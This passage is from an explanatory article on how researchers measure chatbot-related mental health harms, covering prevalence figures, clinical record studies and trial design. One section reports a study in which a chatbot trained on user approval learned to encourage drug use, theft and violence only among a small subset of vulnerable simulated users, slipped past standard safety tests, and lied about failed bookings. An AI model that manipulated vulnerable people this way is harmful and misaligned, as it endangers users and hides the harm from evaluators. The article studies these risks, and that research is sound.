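| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) were still citing these figures a year later in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They equate 0.15% with more than a million people and note that the estimates depend on OpenAI's own classifiers, the software that flags conversations.

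These percentages don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the users' distress. As OpenAI points out, mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress. Suppose that 1,500 of a million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT might have caused none of these cases, or 300 of them. It's also possible that 2,000 people would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT, and that it helped 500 of them to stop. The share is 0.15% in all three scenarios. Even a higher share than in the general population wouldn't prove that ChatGPT caused harm, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already in distress.

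False alarms can also inflate the figures. Suppose 700 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the estimate is 0.16% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these.

The yearly share can also be much larger than the weekly share of 0.15%. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it is nearly 8%.

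Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical center. They found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. Bergson and colleagues think this agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because the figures measure different things. Their figure covers more than three years and includes only patients whose clinicians wrote about the chatbot. OpenAI's 0.07% covers one week and includes users with possible symptoms from any cause, and its 0.01% is a share of messages.

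In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is 0.07%, five times the American share, but the Danish figure includes problems such as eating disorders. Delusions were the main problem in only 11 of the 38 patients, or 0.02% of all those searched. Both studies probably missed many cases, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Neither study can show what would have happened to these patients if they hadn't used a chatbot.

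### Why the people most at risk are missing

Trials lose vulnerable people during recruitment, screening and consent. Someone in acute psychosis often can't give informed consent, and someone with paranoid beliefs may not want to. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that many medical trials exclude the patients who are more likely to be harmed. Trials of AI users often recruit from paid survey panels, which probably include few people who are too ill to complete surveys regularly. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among participants, but it can't show how AI use affects people who never joined.

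Excluding users who are prone to psychosis can hide most of the harm. Suppose that the overall risk of a crisis is 0.1%, and that the 1% of users who are prone to psychosis have 80% of the crises. Their risk is 8%, and everyone else's is about 0.02%. If researchers screen out the prone users, they need nearly 120,000 people per arm to detect a doubling of the risk, instead of 23,500. Even then, the result wouldn't apply to the users most at risk.

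Dropout can also hide rare harms. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that people may leave a study for reasons connected with the outcome. If even 3% of 1,000 participants drop out, researchers don't know what happened to 30 people. If one or two participants had a crisis, they could easily be among those 30.

There are good ethical reasons for many of these exclusions. Researchers shouldn't assign a person with a history of psychosis to a chatbot they expect to confirm delusions. If a participant starts planning suicide, researchers have to step in rather than wait for the final survey. Diel and colleagues' review of 119 articles on mental health harms cites some experiments on milder problems, such as overreliance, but none on delusions or suicide. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" were conceptual, and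 the seventh tested chatbots with simulated users.

But people prone to psychosis already use chatbots, and excluding them from research doesn't protect them from the risks of doing so. A trial that offers them a more cautious chatbot, or help using chatbots less, is much easier to justify than one that adds to their exposure.

### A chatbot that learns to harm a few users

Simulations avoid the ethical problem because nobody can get hurt. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about an urge such as taking drugs, and another language model, playing the user, rated the chatbot's reply. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers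 repeated the cycle several times. When the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot soon learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

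Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not detect the change, as scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better, though it sometimes backfired. In a travel-booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of their trips.

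The experiment shows a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate a rate among people. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves and instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice. They didn't test real users because of the cost and ethical problems. The models were also very small by today's standards.

Later researchers have used simulated users to test finished chatbots. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives each simulated user a psychological vulnerability and an aim for the conversation, then scores the chatbot from 1 to 10 on problems such as reinforcing distorted beliefs. Bergson and colleagues cite recent simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusions.

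Some evidence also suggests that chatbots already on the market treat vulnerable users differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. In exploratory comparisons, it also probed less with people who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. This behavior is much milder than what Williams and colleagues produced, and it may have nothing to do with training on user feedback.

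None of these studies measures harm to people. Diel and colleagues point out that a real user might recognize a bad reply and ignore it.

### Milder problems and people at higher risk

One alternative is to study problems that may come before a crisis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people. If 10% of people normally sleep badly, detecting a rise to 15% takes about 680 people per arm. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist leading the Danish research, proposes measuring volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they talk to a chatbot. The main weakness is that nobody knows how well these measures predict a crisis. A company might stop its chatbot from keeping people up at night without making it less likely to confirm their delusions.

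Researchers could instead recruit people at high risk and have clinicians monitor them. If their risk is 8%, as in the invented example, a trial needs only about 255 people per arm to detect a doubling of that risk. But good clinicians will prevent many of the crises the trial is supposed to count, so the result may understate the danger to someone who uses a chatbot without that monitoring.

It also matters whom researchers recruit. Of the 28 patients whom Bergson and colleagues identified, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, so a trial limited to people already diagnosed with psychosis would have missed most of them. Since 24 of the 28 had received outpatient treatment before, recruiting more widely from clinics might work better. (That share is probably high partly because the study covered only mental health patients.)

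### Tests on millions of users

AI companies can randomly choose which users get a new feature first and compare how many in each group show signs of a crisis. Detecting a 10% relative rise from OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%, to 0.165%, takes about 1.1 million people per group. Most academics can't run a trial that large, but a large AI company easily can.

The main weakness is that the company sees only users' conversations. A user who goes to hospital or dies may look like someone who stopped logging in. A chatbot that makes people less willing to confide in it would seem to have reduced suicidal planning. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, but that measures only what the chatbot wrote. Checking the flagged conversations by hand is also hard. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes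 a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages.

### Starting from the crisis

In a *case-control study*, researchers begin with people who have had a crisis and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who haven't. If 30% of the comparison group used chatbots heavily, and heavy use doubles the odds of a crisis, about 46% of the people with a crisis will have been heavy users. Researchers need only about 140 people in each group to detect that difference, however rare the crisis is.

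The illness may have caused the chatbot use. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake. Hammad and colleagues describe a similar problem with antidepressants, which can appear to cause suicide because doctors give them to people with more severe depression. One study that Diel and colleagues reviewed followed people over time and found that poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the reverse. With dated chat logs, researchers could look at use before the first symptoms. There are few estimates even of how many patients use chatbots for their mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

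Incident reports are the quickest way to learn about a harm that nobody expected, but they can't show how common the harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause. A headline about the case could easily omit that. Reports may also become more frequent because people have started looking for such harms, which Østergaard thinks explains part of the rise in the Danish records.

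Incident databases can make weak evidence look stronger. The Danish researchers stress that their study doesn't prove chatbots caused harm. But the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry about their study in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Its AI-generated summary also describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients", which a reader could mistake for 54,000 chatbot users, though the researchers found notes mentioning chatbots for only 126 patients.
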